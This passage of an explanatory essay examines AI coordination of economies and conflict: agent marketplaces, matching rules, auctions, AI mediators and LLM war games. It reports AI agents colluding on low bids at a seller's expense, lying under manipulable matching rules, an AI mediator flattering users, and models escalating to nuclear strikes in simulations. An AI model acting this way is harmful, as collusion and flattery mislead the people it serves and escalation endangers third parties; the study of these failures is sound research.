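In a real market, high prices would attract new firms to these sectors, but the simulated firms could not move. The planner, meanwhile, set a production target for every sector.

The scoring also favoured the planner. One of the eleven harms was unmet demand for essential goods, and the planner had a special rule that raised their supply towards 94% of demand. In a simulated fuel shortage, 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner, compared with 78% and 67% in the two markets. This shows the value of prioritising essentials, which governments in market economies can also do through emergency reserves or rationing. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner could not lose points for spying on people or forcing them to work.

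The score also compared each sector's total output with what final customers wanted. In the coal and steel economy described earlier, producing 50 tons of coal and 80 tons of steel would count as fully meeting demand, even though the mills and mines would use up 40 tons of the coal and 10 tons of the steel.

For these reasons, Fernández Salguero concludes that the results do not show that planning is superior, and proposes a redesign. These are some of the main changes:

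| In the simulation | In a fair test |
|---|---|
| Only the planner uses the table of inputs | The planner and the firms both need coal to make steel |
| Firms cannot enter empty sectors | Firms can enter at a cost, and the planner also pays for new plants |
| The planner has accurate data on capacity and technology | Everyone sees only part of the picture, and reports can be late, wrong or dishonest |
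| Only the planner gives priority to essentials | Markets can also have reserves, rationing or subsidies |
| The planner's rights violations are always zero | The same rules count violations under both systems |
| The test worlds closely resemble the earlier ones | An independent team designs new worlds after both systems are final |

The test of honesty needs work too. In the simulation, 1,500 participants either all told the truth or all exaggerated their needs, and heavy penalties made exaggeration unprofitable. This leaves open the important question of whether one participant can gain by lying while the others are honest, or a small group by lying together. The simulated auditors never took bribes, although corruption was a problem elsewhere in the program.

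A fair test would also need real data. Fernández Salguero suggests using a country's input–output table and business records, then checking whether the simulation reproduces what happened in a past fuel crisis. Both systems should be able to try inventing products and production methods, with the possibility that these attempts fail. Researchers should also report each harm separately, since a large gain in output can mask a serious violation of rights when both are combined into a single score.

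Testing the parts of each system separately would also help. For example, researchers could compare a planner with a market, first giving both the same emergency reserves and then giving them none. Fernández Salguero expects that the planner would no longer outperform the market every time, and that the results would show which arrangement works better under which conditions.

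## Markets in which AI agents trade for people

Most of the proposals so far put AI at the centre of the economy, but it could instead work for each participant. An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions, such as bidding or negotiating, on someone's behalf. If every person, town and firm had one, the agents could find partners, haggle and close deals among themselves, and nobody would have to gather information about everyone's needs in one place. This arrangement is the main rival to an AI coordinator, because it would keep the market's use of local knowledge while removing much of the effort of trading.

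### A week of trading in Anthropic's office

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, an office market in which AI agents traded for 69 employees. It reported the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers in a Slack channel, replied to each other and closed deals. They had no set procedure for negotiating and could not consult the employees they represented.

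Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, and the employees later exchanged the goods. The employees did not know which market was real, or that some agents used a weaker model, until they had answered a survey.

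Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices different agents got for the same item. Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

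People with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the prices it got.

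The price gap moved money between colleagues without destroying any value, but missing a worthwhile deal hurts both sides. Opus agents may also have been better at finding good trades, in which case the price figures overstate their skill at haggling. The sums were small and the traders were volunteers from one company, but a person who unknowingly lost an eighth of the price on every purchase for years would lose a lot.

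The agents also had little information about their owners. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for a service like this.

### When agents take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger artificial market that Microsoft researchers built. Some agents represent customers, and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent can search a central catalogue, send messages, receive proposals and pay. For example, it might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. If restaurants leave such details off their websites, a person would have to phone round, but an agent can ask them all with almost no effort.

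Bansal and colleagues found that, with ideal search results, the best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The agents were also vulnerable to manipulation. These tests date from October 2025, and newer models may choose more carefully.

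In theory, a large market should waste less than a small one, as it does in the auctions with many traders that Satterthwaite and Williams studied. In those auctions an auctioneer matches the traders, but in an open market agents have to search for partners, and more sellers give them more to search through. Whoever runs the search engine then has considerable influence over who trades with whom, even though the agents make all the decisions.

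### Free negotiation against a central matching rule

Some markets don't use prices. In many places, a central rule matches pupils with schools and trainee doctors with hospitals. The best-known rule is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

Suppose Ana and Ben are looking for work, and a clinic and a school have one job each. Ana and Ben both prefer the clinic, and the clinic prefers Ben. If everyone negotiates freely, Ana might reach the clinic first and sign a contract, which leaves Ben with the school. But Ben and the clinic prefer each other to their current matches, so they have a reason to break their agreements. Economists call a matching stable if there is no such pair and nobody would rather be unmatched.

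Deferred acceptance solves this by making every acceptance provisional. When Ana applies, the clinic holds her application. When Ben applies, it holds his instead and turns Ana down. Ana then applies to the school, which takes her. Nobody has anywhere better to apply, so the matches become final. The result would be the same if Ben had applied first.

Applicants cannot gain by lying about their preferences under this rule, but employers sometimes can. Suppose Ana prefers the clinic and Ben prefers the school, while the clinic prefers Ben and the school prefers Ana. If everyone is honest, both applicants get their first choice. If the clinic falsely claims that Ana is unqualified, she applies to the school, which drops Ben for her. Ben then goes to the clinic, which gets the applicant it wanted by lying. Alvin Roth proved that any rule that always produces a stable matching will sometimes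 let an applicant or an employer gain by lying.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether agents do better with such rules or without them. Each market had five applicants and five places, and the agents used either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In free negotiation, they exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, either with random partners or with partners the applicants chose. Under a central rule, each applicant's agent submitted a ranked list and a computer then assigned the places. The researchers ran 100 trials in each of 30 settings, which differed in the model, the preferences and the story given to the agents.

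| Share of trials | Negotiation, random partners | Negotiation, chosen partners | Best central rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Never above 60% | Mostly below 70%, but up to 100% | At least 86% (deferred acceptance) |
| Efficient for applicants | Never above 46% | Mostly below 70%, but 93% in one setting | At least 99% (applicants choose in random order) |

The last column contains two rules because neither is best at everything. Letting applicants choose in random order ignores what employers want, so it often produces unstable matches. Deferred acceptance sometimes leaves two applicants who would both gain by swapping places. Free negotiation did as well as the central rules in a few settings, but it was not reliable.

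Agents were also more likely than people to report their preferences truthfully when that was their best strategy. On the two sets of preferences that gave the most scope for manipulation, 95% of agents reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of people in a similar experiment. Under the "Boston" rule, which makes each acceptance final immediately and so rewards some lies, the agents often lied and usually got better places as a result. A rule with a loophole that few people would find may therefore work much worse when agents act for them.

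Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, has a more complicated procedure, and Gemini agents reported truthfully under it only about 70–90% of the time. Results also varied with the scenario, even though the underlying problem was the same. On average, 60% of results were efficient when the agents were job seekers and companies, compared with 67% when they were parents and nurseries.

Some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the researchers had told them neither. The agents had probably learned both from published economics, so they might report less honestly under a newly invented rule. Hoshino and colleagues also let only the applicants' side submit lists, so the experiment could not show whether employers' agents would discover the clinic's trick.

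This makes the choice between a market and a central authority seem less stark. Each agent still works out what its owner wants, and the centre only carries out a short, published procedure that anyone can check. Grid operators and Feeding America also combine local bids with central clearing, and deferred acceptance doesn't need AI.

### Whether agents know what they can do

A market for work needs sellers who know roughly what they can do and what it will cost them. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show why. Suppose a finished task is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can do 60% of tasks, while an expensive agent costs $4 and can do 80%. The tasks one agent fails are unrelated to the tasks the other fails. Always using the cheap agent nets an average of $5 per task, and always using the expensive one nets $4.

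If both agents can predict exactly which tasks they can do, a market gives each task to the cheapest agent able to do it and skips tasks neither can do. That raises the average to $7.32. But a manager who knew only the averages could get $6.60 by trying the cheap agent first and using the expensive one if it failed. In this example, the agents' predictions are worth only 72 cents a task, though they would be worth more if failures were hard to detect.

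Real agents predict their own performance much less accurately than the model assumes. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six AI models to predict their success on 93 software repairs and how much text they would have to process. All six solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would use about 1,800 tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, but it used about 56,000.

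These errors have a large effect on bids. If an agent pays a $2 penalty for failing, believes its chance of success is p and expects to spend c on the attempt, the lowest price at which it breaks even is:

(c + 2(1 − p))/p

Without c, Gemini's average prediction of 92.9% implies a bid of about 15 cents, and GPT-5.2's prediction of 63.2% implies $1.16. Each model solved 80.6% of the tasks, which would justify a bid of about 48 cents. In simulated auctions where the buyer's limit was a random price between $0 and $1, Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5%, because Gemini was more confident even though the two were equally good at the tasks.

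Showing each model its own record brought the average prediction much closer to the truth but did not raise profits, probably because a model with a record of failing a fifth of the time still can't predict which attempts will fail. Newer models may predict their own performance better, but a market should have some evidence of that before relying on their bids.

### Auctions against a central controller

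The closest comparisons of a market with a coordinator give both the same agents and tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan let six models bid for 50 repair tasks, then replaced the auction with a single model that read the tasks and assigned the work. Agents solved 27 tasks under the coordinator and 23 under the auction. When bidders could see their own track records, the auction's total rose to 28. But an earlier run of the same auction had reached 29, so chance could explain all of these differences. Better tools mattered far more. GPT-5.2 solved 37 tasks working alone with an interactive workspace.

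In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) studied jobs with several steps. An agent buys the unfinished job, does some work on it and sells it to the next agent, and the last one collects the customer's payment. Suppose a customer pays $1 for an English version of a French text. A Spanish–English translator who expects that dollar will pay well for a Spanish draft, which gives a French–Spanish translator a reason to produce one. Each agent learns from the resale price what its work is worth to later agents, so nobody has to plan the whole chain.

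This breaks down if a step has only one possible buyer. That buyer can offer almost nothing, so the French–Spanish translator can't cover its costs and leaves the market, and the failure spreads back to earlier steps in the chain. With several slightly different competitors at each step, the simulated market recovered and found the cheapest route. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for single auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. The possible loss from strategic bidding shrinks towards zero as more of the bidders become nearly as good as the best one.

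Here is how auctions compared with central controllers that used the same models:

| Task | Controller's success | Auction's success | Cost per task (controller, auction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 54% | 46%, or 56% with track records | No matched figure |
| Questions about news and other documents | 48.4% | 73.4% | 0.035¢, 0.102¢ |
| Questions that combine two facts | 84.8% | 85.0% | 0.042¢, 0.344¢ |
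| Competition mathematics | 72.6% | 74.8% | 0.24 and 0.28 rounds of revision |

In the second row, the auction clearly beat the controller, but its bidders had learned from repeated practice while the controller followed a standard prompting method. With a different learning method, the bidders' success rate was only 40%. A controller with a much stronger model did better than the auction, at 78.8%, but cost about ten times as much.

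The market was also partly centralised. In the tasks with questions, a central AI model scored how relevant each agent was before the agents bid. In the third row, that model accounted for most of the auction's cost. Gemp and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of their system. Fradkin and Krishnan, however, recommend a similar design, in which agents bid and a central system adjusts the bids for each agent's record of keeping its promises.

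Other experiments don't favour either extreme. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a test in which a top model that managed others cost four times as much as open competition and did worse. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same underlying model and tried 15 arrangements between full central control and full local control, without any bidding. An intermediate arrangement had the highest average accuracy in five of six tests. Full local control scored 95% on one set of reasoning problems, compared with 22% for full central control, but on another set local control scored 4% and central control 24%. The intermediate arrangements also split each problem into smaller pieces, which may explain part of their advantage.

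Comparisons can easily favour one side by accident. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers teams of robots, describes a test in which a central planner beat local coordination on four of six tasks. But the planner could see everything, and the individual robots could not. Another study gave both sides the same information and found a trade-off between success and cost, with no overall winner.

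Agents with a common goal may need little central coordination. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), copies of one small model had to divide up a set of destinations. Each copy decided separately how to resolve conflicts, and they agreed at least 96% of the time. The teams took only about 4% longer than the best possible assignment. But these agents shared a goal, and they agreed largely because they were copies. Agents acting for two towns that want the same water would have different instructions, and an error in a shared model could lead every copy to make the same mistake.

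### Whether cheap bargaining makes a coordinator unnecessary

The Coase theorem assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and supporters of agent markets can argue that AI is bringing that cost close to zero. If so, the two towns could renegotiate their shares every hour and pay the fishers for any damage, without needing a river authority.

Evidence supports part of this claim. One agent in Anthropic's market negotiated the sale of 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which would hardly have been worth a person's time. Many useful trades of water or electricity are also too small or too brief for people to arrange. But easier negotiation does not make anyone honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result shows that even when the two sides can exchange any number of messages for free, they still miss some worthwhile trades.

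Large groups also have a free-rider problem. In the earlier example, the towns would give up water worth $2,800 to them, and the fishers would gain $3,200. Suppose the towns own the water and there are 1,000 fishers, who gain $3.20 each. At least 875 of them must pay the full $3.20 to cover the towns' loss. One payment will probably not decide whether the deal succeeds, so each fisher's agent does best to claim that its owner doesn't care about the lake. If more than 125 agents do this, the deal fails, and better agents might spot the opportunity sooner.

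Agents could also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for a resource and each received a share proportional to its bid. In a version with two agents, the whole resource is worth 2 to each. If both bid selfishly, they end up bidding 0.5, and each gets half the resource for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net gain is 0.9. Agents that were told this in their instructions moved towards the low bids without talking to each other.

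This is cooperation for the bidders, but it cuts the seller's income from 1 to 0.2. Companies that share pricing software can coordinate in much the same way. Yao and colleagues found that larger groups did not coordinate like this when they could see only the total of all bids, so an auctioneer can make collusion harder by keeping individual bids secret. An open market where agents bargain freely has no auctioneer to hide the bids.

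Easy bargaining therefore reduces a coordinator's work but doesn't eliminate it. In the river example, a public authority could decide that 40 units must reach the lake and divide rights to the other 80 between the towns. The towns' agents could then trade those rights as often as they liked.

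## Preventing conflict through a mediator

Two towns that bargain over water may miss a deal that would benefit both because each hides how much it values the water. If two states with armies miss such a deal, they may go to war. A mediator talks to both sides and recommends a settlement that either can reject, while an arbitrator can impose one. States rarely accept an arbitrator with real power over them, so an AI peacemaker would probably have to start as a mediator.

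### Why states fight when they could settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both know that war is costly. Like the two towns on the river, they usually have peaceful divisions that both would prefer. Suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of what they dispute. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies anywhere between:

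p − c_A and p + c_B

Since both costs are positive, such a settlement always exists, provided that the states can divide what they are fighting over and their leaders don't enjoy gambling on war.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might fail to settle a dispute. One is private information about strength or willingness to fight, combined with a motive to lie about it. The other is a commitment problem, in which one side will later want to break its promise. Some disputes are also over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne, but Fearon thought states could usually get round this with payments or by taking turns. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems too. A mediator can help mainly with private information, because solving a commitment problem usually requires someone to enforce the agreement.

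The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how private information can block a deal. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts. Revealing the war plans to prove Japan's strength would have helped Russia prepare.

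In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warnings had little effect. A state can make a threat more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffing state would hesitate to do, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

### Two states and one river

Suppose two states dispute a river worth 1, and a war would leave 0.7 for the winner. Each state is either strong or weak. A strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and states of equal strength are equally likely to win.

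| The two sides | What each expects from war | Settlements both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against weak | 0.56 for the strong side, 0.14 for the weak | The strong side gets between 0.56 and 0.86 |
| Equally strong or equally weak | 0.35 each | Either side gets between 0.35 and 0.65 |

If both states knew each other's strength, they could always settle. But suppose each knows only its own strength and thinks the other has a one-in-four chance of being strong. A strong state then expects ¾ × 0.56 + ¼ × 0.35 = 0.5075 from war, so it refuses an equal split. This gives a weak state a reason to pose as strong, since its opponent might then offer it more than half.

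### Why a good mediator sometimes walks away

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how a third party could minimize the chance of war in disputes like this. It begins with an arbitrator who privately asks each side whether it is strong and then imposes a division.

Suppose the arbitrator never lets the two sides fight and gives half to each when their claims match. A strong state will take part only if it can expect a share of at least 0.5075, so it has to get 0.51 against a weak one. An honest weak state then expects ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.49 = 0.4975, but a weak state that claims to be strong expects 0.5075, so weak states will lie. If everyone claims to be strong, everyone gets half, which truly strong states will refuse.

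The solution is to let war happen with some probability when both sides claim to be strong. This deters weak states more than strong ones, because against a strong opponent a weak state expects only 0.14 from war and a strong state expects 0.35. Hörner and colleagues' formulas give a probability of 25% for the river. To make up for the risk, a strong state now gets 0.5225 against a weak one. A weak state expects the same whether it is honest or not:

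- Honest: ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.4775 ≈ 0.494
- Lying: ¾ × 0.5225 + ¼ × (¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.14) ≈ 0.494

Both sides are strong in one dispute out of 16, and a quarter of those disputes end in war, so the overall risk of war is about 1.6%.

A mediator cannot copy this plan. If a strong state learned that its opponent was weak, it would reject 0.5225, because it could expect 0.56 from war. But Hörner and colleagues proved that a mediator who can only make recommendations can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce them. The mediator does this by keeping the strong state unsure whether its opponent is weak.

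When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator recommends 0.56 for the strong state 37.5% of the time and an equal split otherwise. It also usually recommends an equal split when both are strong, so a strong state that receives this recommendation cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. In that case, the opponent is weak with probability 5/7, so war is worth 5/7 × 0.56 + 2/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, and the strong state is just willing to accept the split. Against a weak opponent, it gets 0.5225 on average.

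The mediator must also recommend an unequal split to two weak states at least 19% of the time. Otherwise a strong state could pose as weak and use the recommendation to work out when to attack.

Here is how often different arrangements would lead to war over the river:

| Arrangement | When the two sides fight | Disputes that end in war |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed offer of half each | Whenever either side is strong | 44% |
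| A fixed offer of 0.56 to one side and 0.44 to the other | Whenever the side with the smaller offer is strong | 25% |
| Direct talks, in which each side states its strength once | Six times out of seven when both are strong | 5.4% |
| The best mediator or arbitrator | One time in four when both are strong | 1.6% |
| A mediator that can verify strength | Never | 0% |

Direct talks prevent war less often than mediation because a state that admits weakness reveals it to its opponent. A weak state therefore needs a stronger reason to be honest, so war has to follow more often when both sides claim to be strong in order to deter false claims.

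The risk of war can be higher when strong states are rarer. If each state has only a one in ten chance of being strong, even the best mediator cannot reduce the risk below 3.7%. Weak states are then more tempted to claim to be strong, because their opponent is probably weak. When the chance is 2/7 or more, a strong state is worried enough about meeting another strong state to accept an equal split, and nobody fights.

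### What the mediator needs

The mediator has to meet each side privately and keep what it learns secret. Henry Kissinger made this kind of "shuttle diplomacy" famous in the Middle East in the 1970s. An AI could hold both conversations at once, but if a strong state hacked the AI's records, it could find out that its opponent was weak and attack.

The mediator must also be able to commit to walking away. This is difficult when both states claim to be strong, because two strong states would each rather have half the river than fight. But if the mediator always proposes that split, weak states have a reason to claim to be strong next time. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediation without this commitment may be no better than direct talks.

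An AI might keep such a commitment more reliably than a diplomat, since it could follow a published rule without being under pressure to save the talks. But its owners could still change the rule during a crisis. They would also have to defend a program that, when both sides claim to be strong, deliberately forgoes an available peace deal a quarter of the time.

Mediation's advantage over direct talks depends on what the states are hiding. Hörner and colleagues model a dispute in which states hide facts that affect who would win a war. They note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for shuttle diplomacy when each state hides only how much war would harm it. Hörner and colleagues' model also assumes an impartial mediator with no information of its own and no money to offer.

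### What independent checks could change

Hörner and colleagues have already found the best possible rule, so more computing power would not remove the 1.6% risk, just as it could not remove the lost trades in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. To be sure of preventing every war of this kind, an AI mediator would need information about the two sides' strength that did not come from their own claims.

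It would not need perfect information. Suppose the mediator can detect a false claim of strength with probability d and never wrongly accuses an honest state. It recommends only 0.44 for a state that it catches lying. Even if the mediator never walks away, lying does not pay as long as:

(1 − d) × 0.5075 + d × 0.44 ≤ 0.4975

This holds if d is at least about 15%, so in this simple example, an AI that used satellite pictures to catch one lie in six could prevent every war.

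Real strength is harder to check. Satellite images can show how many tanks a state has, but not how long its population would support a war. In 1914 Germany was unsure whether Britain would fight, and counting British ships would not have revealed Britain's intentions. States may also refuse inspections that could expose a weak point. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose might reassure them, but it needs software that both sides can trust.

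Verification also rewards states for building weapons. If both states are weak, each gets half the river. If one becomes strong and can prove it, it gets at least 0.56 of the river, so it gains by arming whenever that costs less than 0.06 of the river's value. If both arm, each still gets half, and both have wasted the money. A mediator that bases its recommendations on strength may therefore need an arms agreement as well, which brings back the commitment problem.

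### AI-supported dialogue between Israelis and Palestinians

AI has already helped people on opposite sides of a war look for common ground. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. More than 100 peacebuilders took part between April and July 2024. Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank each held their own dialogue before all three groups met in a joint one.

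Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software estimated the missing votes. One of the two methods for finding common ground ranked each answer by its support in the group that liked it least. For example, an answer with 70% support in one group and 65% in the other would rank above one with 95% and 40%. This ranking kept a larger group from outvoting a smaller one.

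A language model then combined the best answers into clear statements, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted on them. At least 84% of participants on every side supported each of the final ten statements, five of which were addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region.

This is impressive in the middle of a war, but the participants were people who already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research, and there was no comparison group to show how much the AI added. The participants had no power to commit a government to anything. They were looking for statements they could all support, while governments have to divide land, water and power that both sides want. The process also didn't involve military strength or the temptation to lie about it.

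The United Nations has used the same dialogue platform more than 60 times, including to support ceasefire negotiations in Libya. In Libya, the dialogues informed human mediators, which is probably a more realistic role for AI than running the negotiations.

### AI against human mediators

The "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for common ground among people who disagree about social or political issues. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) explains that it writes several possible group statements and ranks them by predicting what each participant would prefer. In a 2025 study, Loukas Triantafyllopoulos and Dimitris Kalles tested language models in live discussions and found that ChatGPT 4.0 was the best at bringing people's opinions into line with its proposals. This could mean that it wrote good compromises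 or that it was good at persuading people, and the second would be worrying in a mediator.

Bergen and Kraus compared an AI with professional mediators at talking to each side alone before a negotiation. Mediators often skip this step for lack of time or money. In a survey Bergen and Kraus cite, 34% of mediators skipped substantive conversations before the negotiation in civil cases, and 61% did in family cases.

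In the experiment, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a human mediator, for 8 to 10 minutes. Here are the main results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Measure | AI | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator, before and after | 2.80 to 3.47 | 3.09 to 3.73 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone, before and after | 3.27 to 4.07 | 3.18 to 3.91 |
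| Typical error in guessing the student's preferences | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Share of messages that affirmed the student's views | 36.6% | 18.9% |
| Change in how important the issues seemed to the student | +0.20 | −0.36 |

The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, but the last two rows show a serious weakness. It agreed with them too often, and they seemed to become less flexible, while students who talked to a human became more flexible. If an AI did this with both sides, it could leave them feeling well prepared but further from agreement.

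Bergen and Kraus then instructed the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask how likely students were to get what they hoped for. In a second experiment with 22 students, only 16.8% of the AI's messages were affirming. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but trust in the mediator did not. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between honesty and trust, because the sample was small and the two versions of the AI were tested in separate experiments.

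The roommates were fictional, so nobody negotiated, and the experiment could not show whether either kind of mediator leads to better agreements. The students also had nothing to gain by misleading the mediator about their preferences. Because a government preparing for border talks could gain a great deal by doing so, the AI may be less accurate with governments than it was with students.

A closer test would secretly assign players to be strong or weak, have them divide real money, and let them fight at a cost. Researchers could then compare direct talks, human mediation, and AI mediation. Pairs of strong players would be the most informative, because in the river example the theory predicts they fight 86% of the time after direct talks but only 25% with the best mediator. Players would need many rounds to learn that the mediator really does walk away.

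### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments that put language models in charge of countries give reasons for caution. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play military or foreign policy decision-makers in simulated conflicts. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 study got similar results with 12 newer models.

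In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Nuclear actions led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. The models sometimes chose less violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

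These games exaggerate the danger in some ways. Payne's scenarios were already severe crises, and many included warnings that losing ground would be disastrous. The games also had no human comparison group. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in a wider range of situations and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats 8–22% of the time, depending on the model.

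The options that models are given also affect their choices. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers in a small sample of arms control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. The models in Payne's games might also have been more willing to compromise if they could have offered a concession in return for one.

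In all these studies, the models acted as leaders or advisers on one side, so the results do not show how they would behave as mediators. But governments may use AI advisers, and a mediator would then have to deal with their advice. Two findings from *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) suggest how it might do that. The basic games between AI agents ended in war 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% when the agents could communicate. When the agents knew exactly when the game would end, every game ended in war.

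Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and lost all of them, but escalated sharply as a deadline approached. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Even so, the deadlines that mediators often set to force a decision could backfire if the two sides rely on AI advisers.

A mediator also has to be consistent and impartial, and the models in these studies often were not. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In otherwise identical crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies, but a country that received tougher recommendations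 from a mediator would have good reason to suspect bias.

The language a model is prompted in, or reasons in, can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a nuclear power in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the scenario where the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When the prompt stayed in English and Touchent told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

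A mediator that talks to each side privately in that side's language, as mediation theory recommends, could give the two sides different advice for reasons that neither they nor its developers had noticed. Before anyone uses such a system in a real dispute, developers should give it the same case many times, swapping the languages and the countries' names, and check that its recommendations stay the same.

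## Preventing conflict through an AI that enforces agreements

Mediation does not solve the commitment problem. If one state expects to be much stronger next year, its rival may prefer to fight now. An AI with enough force to stop either side from breaking a deal could remove this reason for war. It would also be the most powerful kind of AI coordinator and the hardest to correct.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

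Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace, because the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an attack that kills the victim.

The same problem can arise more slowly when power shifts. Suppose two states dispute a river worth $1 billion a year for the next ten years. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. A war would destroy a tenth of the river's remaining value and give the rest to the winner. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 60% of $9 billion, or $5.4 billion, and the rising state can expect $3.6 billion.

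Both would do better if the rival got 60% of the river every year and the rising state got 40%. But after one year, the rising state would have only $3.6 billion left to receive under this deal, while a war would be worth 70% of $8.1 billion, or $5.67 billion. So the rising state would demand a larger share, and the rival knows this in advance.

The most the rising state can give its rival as compensation this year is the whole river, worth $1 billion. Over the next nine years, the rising state will accept no less than $5.67 billion, which leaves the rival at most $3.33 billion. The rival would get at most $4.33 billion in total, so it does better by attacking.

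| Outcome | Rising state | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| War now | $3.60 billion | $5.40 billion |
| Peace without an enforcer, on the best terms the rival can expect | $5.67 billion | $4.33 billion |
| A 60–40 split that an enforcer upholds | $4.00 billion | $6.00 billion |

Neither state is lying about its own strength or mistaken about the other's, so a mediator has no false beliefs to correct. Fearon stresses that the rival fears the peace it would have to accept once the other state has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack next year.

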